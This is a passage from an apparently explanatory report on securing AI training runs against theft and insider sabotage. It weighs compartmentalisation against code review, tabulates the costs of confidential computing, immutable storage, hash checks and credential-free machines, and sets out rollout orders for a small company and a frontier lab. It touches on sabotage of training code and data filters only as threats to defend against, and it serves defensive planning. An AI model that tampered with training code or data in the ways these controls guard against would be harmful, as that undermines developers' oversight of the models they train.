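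Secrecy can also conflict with review. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) make compartmentalisation the central principle of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting training techniques from theft, so that few people know the whole system. But limiting who can read the training code also limits who can spot sabotage in it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend separating the teams that build data filters, but acknowledge that this concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole process. For training code, a reasonable compromise is to let few people change it but let at least one reviewer from outside the team read all of it.

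### Adding up the costs

At $2 per GPU-hour, the company's ten-day run costs $3,840 without any of the controls. The next table shows how much each control adds to the cost of this run and of the earlier example, a 60-day pretraining run on 1,024 GPUs that costs about $2.95 million.

| Control | Fine-tuning run | Pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | $1,020 | $0.9 to $2.4 million, plus losses inside each server |
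| Immutable storage | $290 | $31,000 |
| Signature and hash checks | $30 | $3,100 |
| Fresh, credential-free machines | $5 | $20,500 |

The first figure uses the 21% throughput loss that Verma and Drean measured on the same model and type of server. Asad and Grunseid left attestation and start-up time out of their measurements, so a job that restarts often could cost a little more. Confidential computing extends the ten-day run to nearly 13 days, so the storage figure for fine-tuning covers 13 daily checkpoints, each kept for 30 days. The pretraining range for confidential computing comes from the earlier estimate of network delays.

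For the company, the four controls add about $1,350, or 35% of the original bill. Staff time will probably cost more. Two engineers each spending a week on the set-up at $100 an hour would cost $8,000, though later runs could reuse most of their work. In the pretraining run, confidential computing costs at least 16 times as much as the other three controls combined, which add less than 2%.

### Where to start

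RAND generally advises organisations to get the controls at one security level working well before moving to the next. Its third level, the first meant to stop insiders, calls for a security team of at least two dozen people. A small company can't do that, but it can follow RAND's advice for beginners and use existing security products instead of building its own. A sensible order for the small team would be:

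1. Drop any web data that nobody has time to check.
2. Replace stored keys with short-lived tokens, and install packages only from a fixed image. Criminals have already attacked AI developers through stolen credentials and malicious packages, so this is the most urgent technical change.
3. Lock the dataset, checkpoints and finished model, and check their hashes whenever a job loads them.
4. Require a second person to approve changes to the code, the data and the approved hashes.
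5. Make the servers load only the model with the approved hash, and add a signature if other people will download it.
6. Add confidential computing if the cloud provider is a realistic threat.

Confidential computing comes last even though the company could afford the extra $1,020. An ordinary server can run the same hash checks, and they will stop anyone who doesn't control the host. A TEE mainly adds protection from the cloud provider and from intruders in its systems, but the team has to maintain an attestation policy and give up some debugging tools. A company that trains on a client's confidential records might reasonably rank confidential computing higher.

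A frontier laboratory has to expect attacks from governments and its own staff, so it should adopt the three cheaper controls on every large run, along with two-person review and a programme for detecting insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers can probably start now on measures up to their third level, including insider-threat programmes and supply-chain checks. They expect the two highest levels to change how a laboratory works and perhaps to require government help.

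The laboratory should introduce confidential computing in stages. It could start with the key and signing services, because they need no GPUs and a compromise of either would undermine everything else. Post-training jobs that fit on one server could come next. Pretraining can follow once network cards and operating systems support the faster connections. Until then, the laboratory can replay a random sample of training steps. It should also start arranging guarded buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy hardware suppliers now, because these take years to put in place and, without them, a technician with a $159 device could still defeat the TEEs.
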